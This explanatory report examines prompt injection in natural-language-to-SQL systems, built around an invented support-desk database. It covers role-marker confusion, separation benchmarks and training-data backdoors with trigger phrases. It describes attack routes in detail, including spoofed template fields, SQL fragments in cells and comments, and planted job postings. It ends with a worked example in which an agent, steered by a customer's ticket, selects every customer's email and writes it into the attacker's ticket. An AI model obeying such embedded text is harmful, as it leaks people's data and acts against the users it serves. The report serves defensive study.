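# Separating user intent from instructions embedded in data in natural-language-to-SQL systems

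## How does a question in plain language become a database query?

A natural-language-to-SQL system translates a question in ordinary language into a command in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, runs that command, and usually puts the result into words. Researchers mostly call the task text-to-SQL. It lets people who have never learned SQL get answers from a database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) traces the field from hand-written rules and templates, which worked only for narrow subjects, to today's large language models. Companies can now buy text-to-SQL as part of analytics platforms such as Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Data Agents Under Attack*, 2026). Developers also build it into customer-support portals and internal dashboards (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, *Words Become SQL*, 2025).

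The language model in such a system receives the user's question, a description of the database and often some of the stored records as one continuous text. People other than the user may have written parts of it. A sentence that one of them left in a record can change which command runs, or what the user hears back, and the difficulty of preventing this is the problem of separating the user's intent from instructions embedded in data. (The general name for the attack is prompt injection. SQL injection is an older fault that needs no language model.)

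### Tables, statements and accounts

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table records one thing, such as a customer, and each column records one property of it, such as the customer's city. Take an invented company with a support desk, which will serve as the example throughout. Its database has three tables:

| Table | Columns | What one row records |
|---|---|---|
| customers | customer_id, name, email, city | one customer |
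| tickets | ticket_id, customer_id, opened_on, category, message | one message to the support desk |
| discounts | discount_id, customer_id, percent, expires_on | one price reduction for one customer |

The column customer_id appears in all three tables and links them. A ticket holds the number of the customer who sent it but not the customer's name or city, so finding out where a ticket came from means matching that customer number against the customers table. In SQL, this matching is called a join.

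The schema lists the tables, their columns, the type of data in each column (a whole number, a date, text) and any comments that the designers attached. It puts some limits on the data. For example, the column opened_on accepts only dates. But the column message holds text that customers write, and the schema has no way to restrict what that text is about or whom it addresses.

A single SQL command is called a statement. A SELECT statement reads data and ordinarily doesn't change it. INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes them, DELETE removes them, and DROP TABLE removes a table and everything in it. All of these go to the database as short pieces of text through the same connection.

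Any program that connects to the database logs in under an account, whose privileges are set by an administrator. One account might be allowed to read tickets, for example, and another to change discounts as well. The database compares each statement with the privileges of the account that sent it, but has no information about why the program sent the statement or for whom. The lack of information about the user matters a good deal for assistants, because the employees who type questions often share a single account that belongs to the assistant. Wang and colleagues warn that such a shared account may have wider privileges than the person currently asking. Pedro and colleagues write that assistants often hold broad credentials. In an earlier study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the same team (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues) built a simulated job marketplace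 whose chatbot used an account that could reach every table and run any kind of statement. Nothing in the software prevented the chatbot from using such an account, but a laboratory set-up can't show how common these accounts are in companies.

### From the request to the statement

On Wednesday 7 October 2026 a manager at the invented company types a request: "What did customers in Leeds complain about last week?" A correct statement for it is:

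```sql
SELECT tickets.opened_on, tickets.message
FROM tickets
JOIN customers ON customers.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds'
  AND tickets.category = 'complaint'
  AND tickets.opened_on >= '2026-09-28'
  AND tickets.opened_on < '2026-10-05';
```

The first line lists the columns to return. The next two take the tickets and join each one to the customer who sent it. The remaining lines filter the results by city, by whether the ticket is a complaint, and by date, with "last week" translated as Monday 28 September to Sunday 4 October. The manager might have meant the past seven days instead. A person would probably ask which was meant, but most systems pick one. The statement doesn't use the email column or the discounts table because the request doesn't require them.

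Dave and colleagues define the translation task formally. Given a question $q$ and a schema $S$, the system should return

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

which means: among all possible statements $Q$, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given the question and the schema. The definition has two inputs, and the stored records are not one of them. On paper, then, no customer's message could influence the statement. Working systems depart from this at several steps.

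The pipeline begins by choosing tables and columns, which researchers call schema linking. This is easy with three tables, but the databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a collection of test problems from real company use, often have more than 1,000 columns. A description of that size can leave little room for anything else in a prompt, so systems first narrow the schema to the parts that seem relevant. A word in the request may fit several columns, as in Dave and colleagues' example of "name", which could be an actor's or a director's. It may also fit none, as when the request says "complain" and the relevant table is called "tickets". Comments in the schema help, so systems pass them to the model along with the names. Zhu and Choi (2026) point out in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* that a mistake in schema linking is serious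 because every later step works from the wrong tables. Of the 13 other leading systems whose components they compare, 10 have a separate step for schema linking.

Next the system has to match the words of the request to values stored in the tables. The city column might contain "Leeds", "LEEDS" or "Leeds, UK", and complaints might carry the code "C". In BIRD (*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*), a widely used collection of test questions, the stored values mostly keep the format they had in their original databases, because real data is untidy. A model given only the schema must guess how values are written. If it guesses wrong, the filter matches no rows and produces no error message, so the manager wrongly concludes that nobody in Leeds complained. To avoid this, many systems look into the tables beforehand. Some search for stored values that resemble words in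 the request, and others copy a few sample rows of each table into the prompt. If the sample includes rows from the tickets table, the model reads text written by customers before it writes any SQL.

The system then assembles the prompt. Pedro and colleagues reproduce the default template of LangChain, a popular framework for connecting language models to other software. The template first tells the model that it is an expert in PostgreSQL, a common database system. It then instructs the model to limit the number of rows, ask only for the columns that the question needs, and use only columns that appear in the table descriptions. A fixed sequence of labelled fields follows for the question, the query, the result and the answer. The template has two placeholders near the end, one for the table descriptions and one for the user's question. LangChain fills them in and sends everything to the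 model as a single prompt.

The model writes the SQL statement by continuing this text. It fills in the query field, and LangChain stops the output at the label for the result. Many research systems do more at this stage. Eight of the 13 in Zhu and Choi's comparison revise their statements over several rounds, for example by running a draft and feeding the error message back to the model. Seven write several candidates and select one, by a vote or with a second model. Running a draft can also bring text stored in the database into the prompt, if the system shows the model the rows that the draft returned.

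LangChain then extracts the finished statement from the model's output and executes it under the assistant's account. Pedro and colleagues report that popular frameworks have historically done this with very little filtering. In the example, the database returns the dates and full messages of last week's complaints from Leeds.

To produce the answer, LangChain appends these rows to the earlier prompt, which already contains the template, schema, request and SQL statement, and sends it all to the model again. The model fills in the last field, and the manager reads a sentence or two about late deliveries and a faulty kettle. Because the manager asked what customers said, the prompt must include their words at this step, at least if the same model is to summarise them.

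| Step | Text that joins the prompt | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tables and columns | names and comments from the schema | the database's designers, and anyone else who can edit comments |
| Matching stored values | similar values, sample rows | customers, staff, outside suppliers of data |
| Filling the template | rules, the request | the developers, the user |
| Writing and revising the statement | error messages, rows from trial runs | the database software, and whoever wrote the rows |
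| Wording the answer | the rows that the statement returned | whoever wrote the rows |

### The SQL chain and the database agent

The pipeline above writes one final statement for each request. LangChain calls this an SQL chain. It also offers an SQL agent, in which the model may run several statements before it answers. After each statement, the result goes back into the prompt, and the model either answers or queries again. This report uses "database agent" as the general term for such systems.

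Agents exist because a single SQL statement is often not enough. If the filter on "Leeds" returns nothing, an agent can list the distinct values in the city column, find "LEEDS", and try again, where a plain chain would report that there were no complaints. This kind of exploration is almost necessary with large company databases. According to Dave and colleagues, the Spider 2.0 problems often require inspecting the schema, running partial queries, checking intermediate results and fixing mistakes. Wang and colleagues use the wider term "data agent" for systems that also run Python programs and read files. In their example, an analyst asks for anomalies in fourth-quarter sales by region and gets back a chart, a table or a short report, after a series of tool calls that the analyst did not specify.

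Now suppose that one of last week's Leeds tickets is mostly an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but the customer has added a line asking the assistant to list other customers' email addresses too.

In a plain SQL chain whose prompt contains no sample rows, the model reads this line only after the statement has run and returned only dates and messages. The line may make the model word its answer badly (it might announce that it will now list the addresses, or make some up), but the real addresses are not in the prompt unless a customer happened to write one into a message. In a database agent, the model reads the same line while it can still write statements, and the next one might select the email column for every customer. That would be valid SQL that only reads data, and the assistant's account needs access to the customers table anyway to filter by city. Unless an administrator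 has restricted the account column by column, the database will run the statement.

What an instruction planted in the data can achieve depends heavily on how many statements the system may write after reading that data, whatever the quality of the model. Na2SQL, one of five applications that Pedro and colleagues tested, executes exactly one statement per prompt, so attacks that need a second statement could not work there. The protection is partial because planted text can still influence the wording of the answer, and it disappears if a chain looks at sample rows before writing its query. Agents also lack this protection, since most of what makes them useful depends on writing statements after reading data.

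### How accurate the systems are without an attacker

Evaluators usually measure execution accuracy. They run the system's SQL statement and a reference statement on the same database, and count the answer as correct if the results match. The BIRD benchmark contains 12,751 pairs of questions and SQL statements over 95 databases, and data engineers and database students set its human baseline of 92.96%. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a top score of 82% on the BIRD leaderboard in August 2026, up from just below 70% in 2024.

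Other recent figures are not directly comparable with this one because they measure different things. In June 2026 Google claimed first place on BIRD for Gemini-SQL2 with 80.04%, against about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The claim presumably concerns BIRD's separate track for single trained models, where, as Google Cloud explains, the rules restrict elaborate preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks. Zhu and colleagues report scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, but on a subset of BIRD with corrected reference statements. On that same subset, Zhu and Choi report 93.0% for their own version of the open model Kimi-K2.6, which they trained on 2,500 expert-checked examples. That score uses the most common result from 16 answers to each question;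 with a single answer the model scores 91.4%. They describe their result as human-level, but it comes from their own test and the human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so the evidence supports little more than calling the model roughly comparable to the human baseline.

The corrections matter because the reference answers are in poor condition. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, went through 498 questions from BIRD with an AI reviewer and human SQL experts and found faults in 52.8% of them. In one, the question asks about grades 1 to 12 and the reference statement counts kindergarten as well. Their tally includes ambiguous questions and wrong background notes, so it does not mean that half of the reference statements are wrong. Still, when they corrected a sample of 100 questions and scored 16 systems again,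 one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. (Several of the same researchers built the 93% model, and an interest in clean data runs through all of this work. The audit's individual findings are easy enough to check, however.)

Spider 2.0 is closer to what companies need, and its scores have risen faster. Dave and colleagues note that an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0% of the problems in the original study. As of 31 May 2026, the top score on XLANG Lab's leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 self-contained questions, was 90.31. Much of the spread below that score comes from the software around the model. Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78 in XLANG Lab's own basic agent, and 38.39 and 61.43 in agents from two companies. Here too, there is some reason to doubt the reference answers. Jin and Zhu found errors in 62.8% of the 121 that were public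 in August 2025, though the maintainers have since revised them.

Real requests are often vaguer than test questions, and a newer benchmark, *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), tests systems on ambiguous requests over a dialogue of about seven or eight turns. To study ambiguity alone, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gave a model the clarification of every critical ambiguity in advance and kept only the questions it then answered correctly. That left 171 of 300 questions in the smaller set (57%) and 225 of 600 in the larger (37.5%), so misunderstanding the user is evidently only part of the problem.

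When a system fails, the user often can't tell. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such failures deceptive because the SQL statement is valid, runs, and returns data plausible enough for the user to act on. Their checking methods, which compare a statement with the request without knowing the right answer, flagged 64% of a strong system's errors. Even checking against a reference answer can miss errors, since a wrong statement can return the right rows by luck on a particular database. Zhu and Choi measured an average false positive rate of 32.8% for grading by results alone.

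For the support desk, then, a bad SQL statement is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the log shows that the assistant selected the names and email addresses of all customers. The model may have followed the line in the Leeds ticket. Or it may have interpreted the request as asking who complained, added the email column as a convenience, and lost the city filter while repairing a join. Both could produce identical statements, so an investigator would need the complete prompt, including the rows the model had read by then, to have much chance of telling which happened.

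## Why can the model not tell a request from text it has merely read?

Databases had their own version of this problem long before anyone connected a language model to one, and programmers found a cure. Suppose the invented company has a web page where staff type a city and get a list of customers. A careless programmer builds the statement by pasting the typed text between two quotation marks:

```sql
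SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = '[typed text]';
```

This works for Leeds but fails for King's Lynn, because the apostrophe ends the city's name early and the database then tries to parse "s Lynn" as SQL. Here the result is only an error message. But in an attack called SQL injection, someone who knows SQL can type a quotation mark followed by valid SQL, and the database will execute it with all the privileges of the page's account.

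The cure is a parameterised query:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = $1;
```

The program sends this line with a placeholder, $1, where the city belongs. The database's parser, which works out a statement's grammar, fixes the query's structure as reading one column of one table and comparing the city with one value. The typed text is sent separately and inserted after parsing, so a quotation mark in it is just another character. Typing "King's Lynn" now finds the customers in King's Lynn. If someone types SQL instead, the database looks for customers in a city with that name and finds none.

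Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without anyone having to judge whether the typed text looks malicious. In *100 percent*, the developer Simon Willison holds any fix for prompt injection to the same standard. He says parameterised queries protect his systems completely, and if he forgets one, he can correct the mistake and be fully protected again.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no separate input for data values. Software splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates which token is likely to come next. Chat systems add role markers, special tokens that show where the developer's rules, the user's message or a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give these roles different authority. But the model processes the markers with the same learned calculation as the rest of the prompt, so they make it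 more likely to respect those differences, sometimes only slightly, and don't guarantee that it will.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly role markers affect four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then applied it to real user messages that they had marked as tool output. The classifier gave "user" a probability of between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, although this would have been near zero if the markers alone determined the role. The tool marker had some effect (in one model the probability of "tool" rose from 0.0% to 9.3%),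 but the style of the text mattered far more.

The same researchers ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, varying how they presented the planted text. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts the classifier rated least user-like to 70% among those it rated most user-like. This is a particular problem for a support desk, because the messages in its tickets table are requests from people who want the company to do something, so they sound like a user even when nobody is attacking.

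Models can also learn to use cues that merely coincide with the role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to obey only the system prompt and treat the user's text as material to work on. When they swapped the contents of the two positions, the output hardly changed, because the model had learned to obey certain kinds of task, whichever position they were in. Extra training examples reduced that habit, but the model then favoured whatever was closest to the start of the prompt. On one test, putting a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. The model is from 2024 and the numbers have surely changed since, but newer models can still pass a test of role separation for the wrong reason.

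Two preprints from 2026 claim to prove that training cannot close the gap. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that if a system decides what counts as a command from the text alone, some text will exist that imitates a command well enough to pass. They offer a sketch of a proof, and it comes close to restating the claim. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give more of the mathematics. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the distributions of the model's internal representations for trusted and untrusted text. The lowest achievable error in guessing the source from one representation, when both sources are equally common, is

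$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, P')\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The error is therefore zero only without any overlap. A single word has the same initial representation whoever wrote it, so at that level overlap is certain. At the later layers, where the model has combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. They then add that training covers finitely many examples and can't guarantee behaviour on the rest.

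That last step applies to everything a model learns, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a given attack works. In the paper's own small test, two open models refused all five injections. The theorems support a fairly modest claim, that training alone won't provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query provides. They don't establish how often a well-trained model fails.

Even perfect markers would leave another obstacle. A parameterised query suits a case where the programmer knows the structure in advance and only a value is missing, but in a text-to-SQL system the model chooses the structure after reading the prompt. The manager's request could need one table or three, a list or a count. Placeholders don't help with that choice, since they can stand for a city but not for a table or a list of columns. A developer can ask the model to write $1 where a city belongs, which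 is sensible for places like King's Lynn. But if a sentence in a sample row has already led the model to add the email column, the database receives that column as part of the query's structure.

### Is the comparison with SQL injection still useful?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. A database engine treats commands and values differently, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Filters, training and marking data are all attempts to add one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully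 fixed.

The essay instead proposes an older concept, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The support-desk assistant fits this description, because a customer in Leeds can't read the customers table, but the assistant can, and the customer's message may get it to do so. Programmers can repair ordinary confused deputies, but David C describes a language model as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage. The essay also passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the Leeds tickets, the assistant would then have no more access than a Leeds customer. That would block the query for everyone's email addresses, along with most of what the manager might want next.

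Bhattarai and Vu, writing two months later though not in reply, keep the comparison and group SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, in which software also executes data as commands. They argue that engineers succeeded in each case by building a boundary into the architecture, and that agents need the same. In their design, the model may only propose actions from a fixed list, and a conventional program decides whether to allow each one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar comparison with computer memory, where operating systems keep code in areas that a program can execute but not overwrite, and data in areas that it can overwrite but not execute.

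The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. David C also wants fixed-rule safeguards outside the model, and Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee covers only forbidden actions, so a permitted action can still do harm. For the support desk, a conventional program could block DROP TABLE. But unless it also had some record of what the manager asked for, it would let through a statement that reads the email column, because the assistant's account is allowed to read that column. The comparison is therefore a good reason to put the boundary outside the model, but that boundary will not catch as much as a parameterised query does.

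Developers could also apply the old fix literally and restrict the agent to statements they have written in advance. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a paper on database agents, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) object that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. The restriction would therefore defeat much of the purpose of text-to-SQL, which is largely to handle requests that nobody predicted.

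### The separation requirement

What exactly would a system have to do to match the parameterised query? Write $q$ for the request, $m$ for the trusted schema and $u$ for all the untrusted text in the prompt. The system, $f$, turns them into a statement:

$$s = f(q, m, u).$$

The separation requirement is

$$f(q, m, u) = f(q, m, u') \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } u'.$$

The same request and schema must produce the same SQL statement, whatever text $u$ outsiders have written. Most models generate output partly at random, so the precise requirement is that $u$ not change the probability of any possible statement. A schema comment that outsiders can edit belongs to $u$, even though the database stores it with the schema.

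An SQL chain whose prompt contains only the request and a trusted schema meets the requirement, because there is no $u$ for the statement to depend on. A chain that adds sample rows has no such assurance. A database agent breaks the requirement by design:

$$s_1 = f(q, m, \varnothing), \qquad r_1 = D(s_1), \qquad s_2 = f(q, m, r_1).$$

Here the agent writes its first statement without seeing untrusted text. The database $D$ then returns the rows $r_1$, which the agent reads before writing its second statement. If the agent is looking up how the city column spells Leeds, the correct second statement depends on whether it finds "LEEDS" or "Leeds, UK". An agent that met the requirement would write the same second statement in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

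The requirement is too strict for any system that has to look at the data before it can write a good query. Pant and colleagues also note that forbidding all influence of untrusted text would rule out ordinary question answering. They propose a weaker property, under which a decision such as whether to use a tool must be the same for $u$ and $u'$ if the two have the same meaning for the task. This would rule out attacks that work by adding meaningless characters or an unusual encoding. It does much less about the Leeds customer who asks in plain English for other people's addresses, because a ticket with that line means something different from a ticket without it. The two tickets would count as equivalent if someone declared the line irrelevant to the task, but deciding which sentences are relevant is the problem the property was meant to solve.

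The answer can also change while the SQL statement stays the same. Suppose the manager asks how many complaints came from Leeds last week, and the system always writes the same COUNT statement. Customers can rightly change the answer by complaining more, but the manager receives only a number. If the manager asks what customers said, their messages go to the model that words the answer. A line planted in one of those messages could make the model leave out the other complaints, giving the manager a false picture even though the requirement was met.

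### Measuring separation in models

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, introduced the first quantitative measure of separation. They treat a model $g$ as taking two inputs, an instruction and some data. They then take a task $t$, a piece of data $d$ and a short unrelated command $x$, called the probe, and compare what happens when the probe is in one input or the other:

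$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\bigl(g(t,\, x+d),\; g(t+x,\, d)\bigr).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how different the two output distributions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A higher score is better. A model that joined its two inputs together would score 0, because the position of the probe would make no difference.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers built a test with 9,160 examples, called SEP. In one, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" almost certainly appears if the model carries out the probe, and almost certainly doesn't if the model only analyses its sentiment. They call such a word a witness. With $w_i$ for the witness, and $y_i^I$ and $y_i^D$ for the outputs with the probe in the instruction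 and in the data, the practical score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^D\}}{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I\}}.$$

It counts only the probes that the model carries out when it is supposed to, and gives the share of those that it leaves alone in the data. A separate utility score gives the share that it carries out when it is supposed to. Some of the 2024 results, in per cent:

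| Model | Separation, plain | Separation, best prompt wording | Separation, after further training | Utility, plain | Utility, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |

Larger models were no better than small ones at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate well partly because they can't manage two tasks at once, and Gemma-2B's low utility fits that explanation. GPT-4 did much better when the prompt told it which part was data, though it was also used to help write the test. Even with a separation score of 95.3%, it carried out roughly 400 probes that it should not have. Higher separation mostly came with lower utility, and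 the loss was severe for Llama-2.

All of these models are now old. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, August 2026) used the SEP examples to test Qwen3.6-27B, a current open model. It reports attack success rates, where lower is better. These rates can't be compared with the earlier scores because the attacker actively tries to make the model carry out the probe. At least one of six standard ways of inserting the probe worked on the unmodified model in 99.4% of cases. After training with the paper's own method, that fell to 1.3%.

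A harder test used an attacker model trained specifically against each version of Qwen and allowed ten tries per example. It succeeded in 97.9% of cases against the unmodified model and 9.0% against the version using the new method. Against the strongest earlier training method, the standard insertions succeeded in a fairly low 28.9% of cases, but the trained attacker succeeded in 94.0%. Low success rates for fixed attacks are therefore weak evidence of separation. Utility on SEP was almost unchanged with the new method (88.0% before, 88.6% after), so the large loss of utility seen in 2024 isn't inevitable.

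Neither study tested SQL. SEP moves one command between two positions and checks whether the model obeys it, whereas the separation requirement keeps the position fixed, varies the text, and forbids any effect on the SQL statement, even one unrelated to obedience. A model with a perfect SEP score could still write a different query because a sample row contained "LEEDS".

### When the user wants stored text followed

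Following an instruction in the data is sometimes correct in a database, although SEP always treats it as a mistake. Suppose the company adds a refunds table whose amount column has the comment "amounts are in pence". When the manager asks for last month's refunds in pounds, the SQL statement has to divide by 100. A model that ignored the comment would report a total 100 times too large.

That comment is worded as a fact, but the designer could equally have written an order, "divide by 100 to get pounds", and the correct query would be the same. A model therefore can't rely on grammar to decide which comments to act on. It can't rely on relevance to query writing either, because a comment that tells it to add the email column to every result is also about writing queries. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of models that write program code, found that a plain instruction in a comment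 was enough to make the models it tested produce insecure code. The study interprets this as the models following the comment as they would any other instruction. It covers open models with light safety training, and code comments differ slightly from schema comments, but the two are closely similar.

In practice, the model may follow comments that only the database's designers can edit, because these belong to the trusted schema $m$. This does not hold for comments that suppliers or many employees can edit. An outsider could even do damage without writing an instruction, by changing "pence" to "pounds" in a comment.

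The harder case is a request that itself points to untrusted text. The manager types: "Give the customer in ticket 4712 what they were promised." The assistant, a database agent, first has to read the ticket:

```sql
SELECT customer_id, message FROM tickets WHERE ticket_id = 4712;
```

Suppose the message comes from customer 318, who reports a broken kettle and writes that someone on the phone promised 20% off until the end of the year. The obvious next statement is:

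```sql
INSERT INTO discounts (customer_id, percent, expires_on)
VALUES (318, 20, '2026-12-31');
```

The 20 and the date come from text a customer wrote. A different message should produce a different statement, so no assistant can both meet the separation requirement and carry out this request. Perfect role markers wouldn't help much, because even a model that correctly identified the message as untrusted data would still have to take the number from it.

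*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a policy for such cases would have to find the new instructions inside the data and then decide whether to follow them. Studies of separation mostly avoid that decision. In their experiments on role markers, Wang and colleagues left out cases where the lower-ranking text may contain valid instructions, because a failure there would be ambiguous. Peng and colleagues state that their method needs a clear signal about which text is trusted, and that it can't secure an agent that must work this out from context. Their 9.0% figure therefore doesn't apply to ticket 4712.

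The manager's request, though, covers only one customer and whatever that customer was promised. It doesn't cover a second discount for the customer's sister or a change to everybody's discounts, even if the ticket asks for them. Someone could set those limits before the assistant reads the ticket by writing a parameterised INSERT statement with placeholders only for the percentage and the date. Text from the ticket could then fill the placeholders but not add another command.

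However, the gap for the percentage would accept 90 as readily as 20. A maximum discount would help a little, but a customer who was promised 10% could still claim 20%. The company's tables don't record what the employee said on the phone, so the model can't check the claim, and the assistant should probably ask the manager.

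## By which routes does embedded text reach the query or the answer?

An outsider doesn't need a login to influence the support desk's assistant. They can send a ticket, and some employee will eventually ask a question whose answer includes it. In their study of data agents, Wang and colleagues distinguish this attacker, an external contributor of data, from an internal user who types requests and can see the answers. The two could work together, but in most of the study's attacks the contributor plants the text and an honest employee later triggers it with an ordinary request.

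The routes differ mainly in whether the model reads the text before or after it writes a statement.

### Text that the model reads before it writes a statement

The most obvious route is the question box. At the invented company only employees can type there, but a public website may offer its assistant to anyone. An attacker can ask for a forbidden command directly. The developer's template may rule that out, but Pedro and colleagues describe a way around this restriction. LangChain's template has labelled fields, and the attacker types the same labels inside the question, filling them in as if the forbidden command had already run successfully. Because a model continues the text it receives, it tends to repeat the pattern and write the command in the field that LangChain executes.

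In an early study, *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put fragments of SQL into questions for six commercial tools, and all six produced harmful statements. One of the tools, Baidu's UNIT platform, removed suspicious characters from questions, except in strings that matched a table cell. The researchers therefore uploaded a table with an SQL fragment in one cell, then asked a question containing that fragment, which took down one of the platform's servers.

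The separation requirement doesn't cover the question box, because whatever the user types there is the request. The concern on this route is whether the user has the privileges to see or change the data.

Table and column comments enter the prompt during schema linking and usually stay there while the model writes the SQL. A company that imports tables from a supplier may also import the supplier's comments. Comments are useful to an attacker because a single comment can affect every request that uses the table. However, false facts in comments, description fields and similar places were the least effective of the four ways Wang and colleagues tried to mislead agents. The agent often never looked at those fields during ordinary analysis. A simpler system that pastes every comment into every prompt would not have this accidental protection.

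A ticket can change what an SQL chain writes mainly through sample rows and matched values. An attacker can't easily predict whether a particular ticket will be among a few sample rows. But if the system searches for stored values that resemble the request, the attacker can make a match more likely by using words that employees are likely to type, such as "complaint" and "Leeds". Wang and colleagues also put fragments of SQL into cells and comments, and some agents copied them into their next query.

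Many systems also store earlier questions with approved SQL statements and add the closest matches to the prompt as examples. Others store business definitions, such as that a customer counts as active for 90 days after an order. Analysts usually write both. But if the system saves every statement that a user marks as helpful, any user can add an example, and if that example lacks a necessary filter, later statements may lack it too. The model needs these examples and definitions to interpret the request correctly, so a developer can't tell it to ignore them, and the company can only control who writes them.

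### Text that arrives with results and files

Query results can include instructions written by whoever created the rows. Pedro and colleagues give the example of an online job board where an attacker posts a vacancy containing an order to tell everyone that there are no jobs. When a job seeker asks for the five most recent postings, the model writes a correct SELECT statement, so someone checking the SQL log later would find nothing wrong. The database returns five postings, including the attacker's, but the model then reports that no jobs are available.

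Users also upload spreadsheets, reports and policy documents, often sent to them by someone else. An agent may read such a file at any point, so the file's text can affect the SQL statements as well as the answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' attacks, the agent converts an uploaded document containing false content into database records. When another analyst later asks about the same subject, the agent reads that content from an ordinary table. Unless the software recorded the source during the conversion, nothing in the table shows that an outsider wrote the content.

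### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before there is any prompt, by tampering with the examples from which the model learns SQL. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, study an attacker who takes a freely available model, trains it further on a mixture of good and bad examples, and uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face, where developers look for models to use. Each bad example pairs a question containing a trigger, such as two question marks at the end instead of one, with harmful SQL that might cancel the filter, stall the database or delete a table. The resulting model handles normal questions as before but writes harmful SQL when a question contains the trigger.

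About 30 poisoned examples, or 0.44% of the 7,000 in the training set, were enough for an attack success rate of 79.41%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changes. In one version of the attack, with ten times as much poison, the T5-Base model scored 61.22% on clean questions, against 61.51% for an unpoisoned model. The models in these tests have between 60 million and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial assistants, so the figure of 30 may not carry over. *TrojanSQL*, an earlier study (2023), reported success rates of up to 99% for medium-sized models with further training and up to 89% for large models steered only by prompting.

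Lin and colleagues point out that, even without a careless download, an attacker could replace a trusted model with a poisoned one during an update, or slip bad examples into a public dataset that an honest company uses for its own training.

This attack needs no embedded instruction. An SQL chain with no untrusted text in its prompt still meets the separation requirement after such training. The fault is in the function $f$ itself. The person who types the trigger may be the attacker, or may just be an employee who likes to end questions with two question marks. (In the backdoors that Peng, Zhang and colleagues built in 2022, the triggers were spells from a Harry Potter novel, which nobody at a support desk would type by accident.)

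### The Leeds ticket in an SQL chain and in an agent

In the earlier example, a Leeds customer's ticket includes a line asking for other customers' email addresses. Suppose that this customer's number is 204, that customers can read their own tickets on the company's website, and that the line asks the assistant to put the addresses into a new ticket for customer 204.

In a plain SQL chain, the model reads this line only when it writes the answer. It may well act on the line by writing a valid SELECT statement for the email column. But LangChain treats the model's output at this step as text for the manager to read, so no part of the program would send that statement to the database.

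An agent's program works in a loop and runs any further statement that the model writes. Having read the tickets, the model can therefore produce this:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers;
```

The program runs the statement and adds the names and addresses to the prompt. The model's next output might be:

```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (customer_id, opened_on, category, message)
VALUES (204, '2026-10-07', 'reply', '[names and addresses]');
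```

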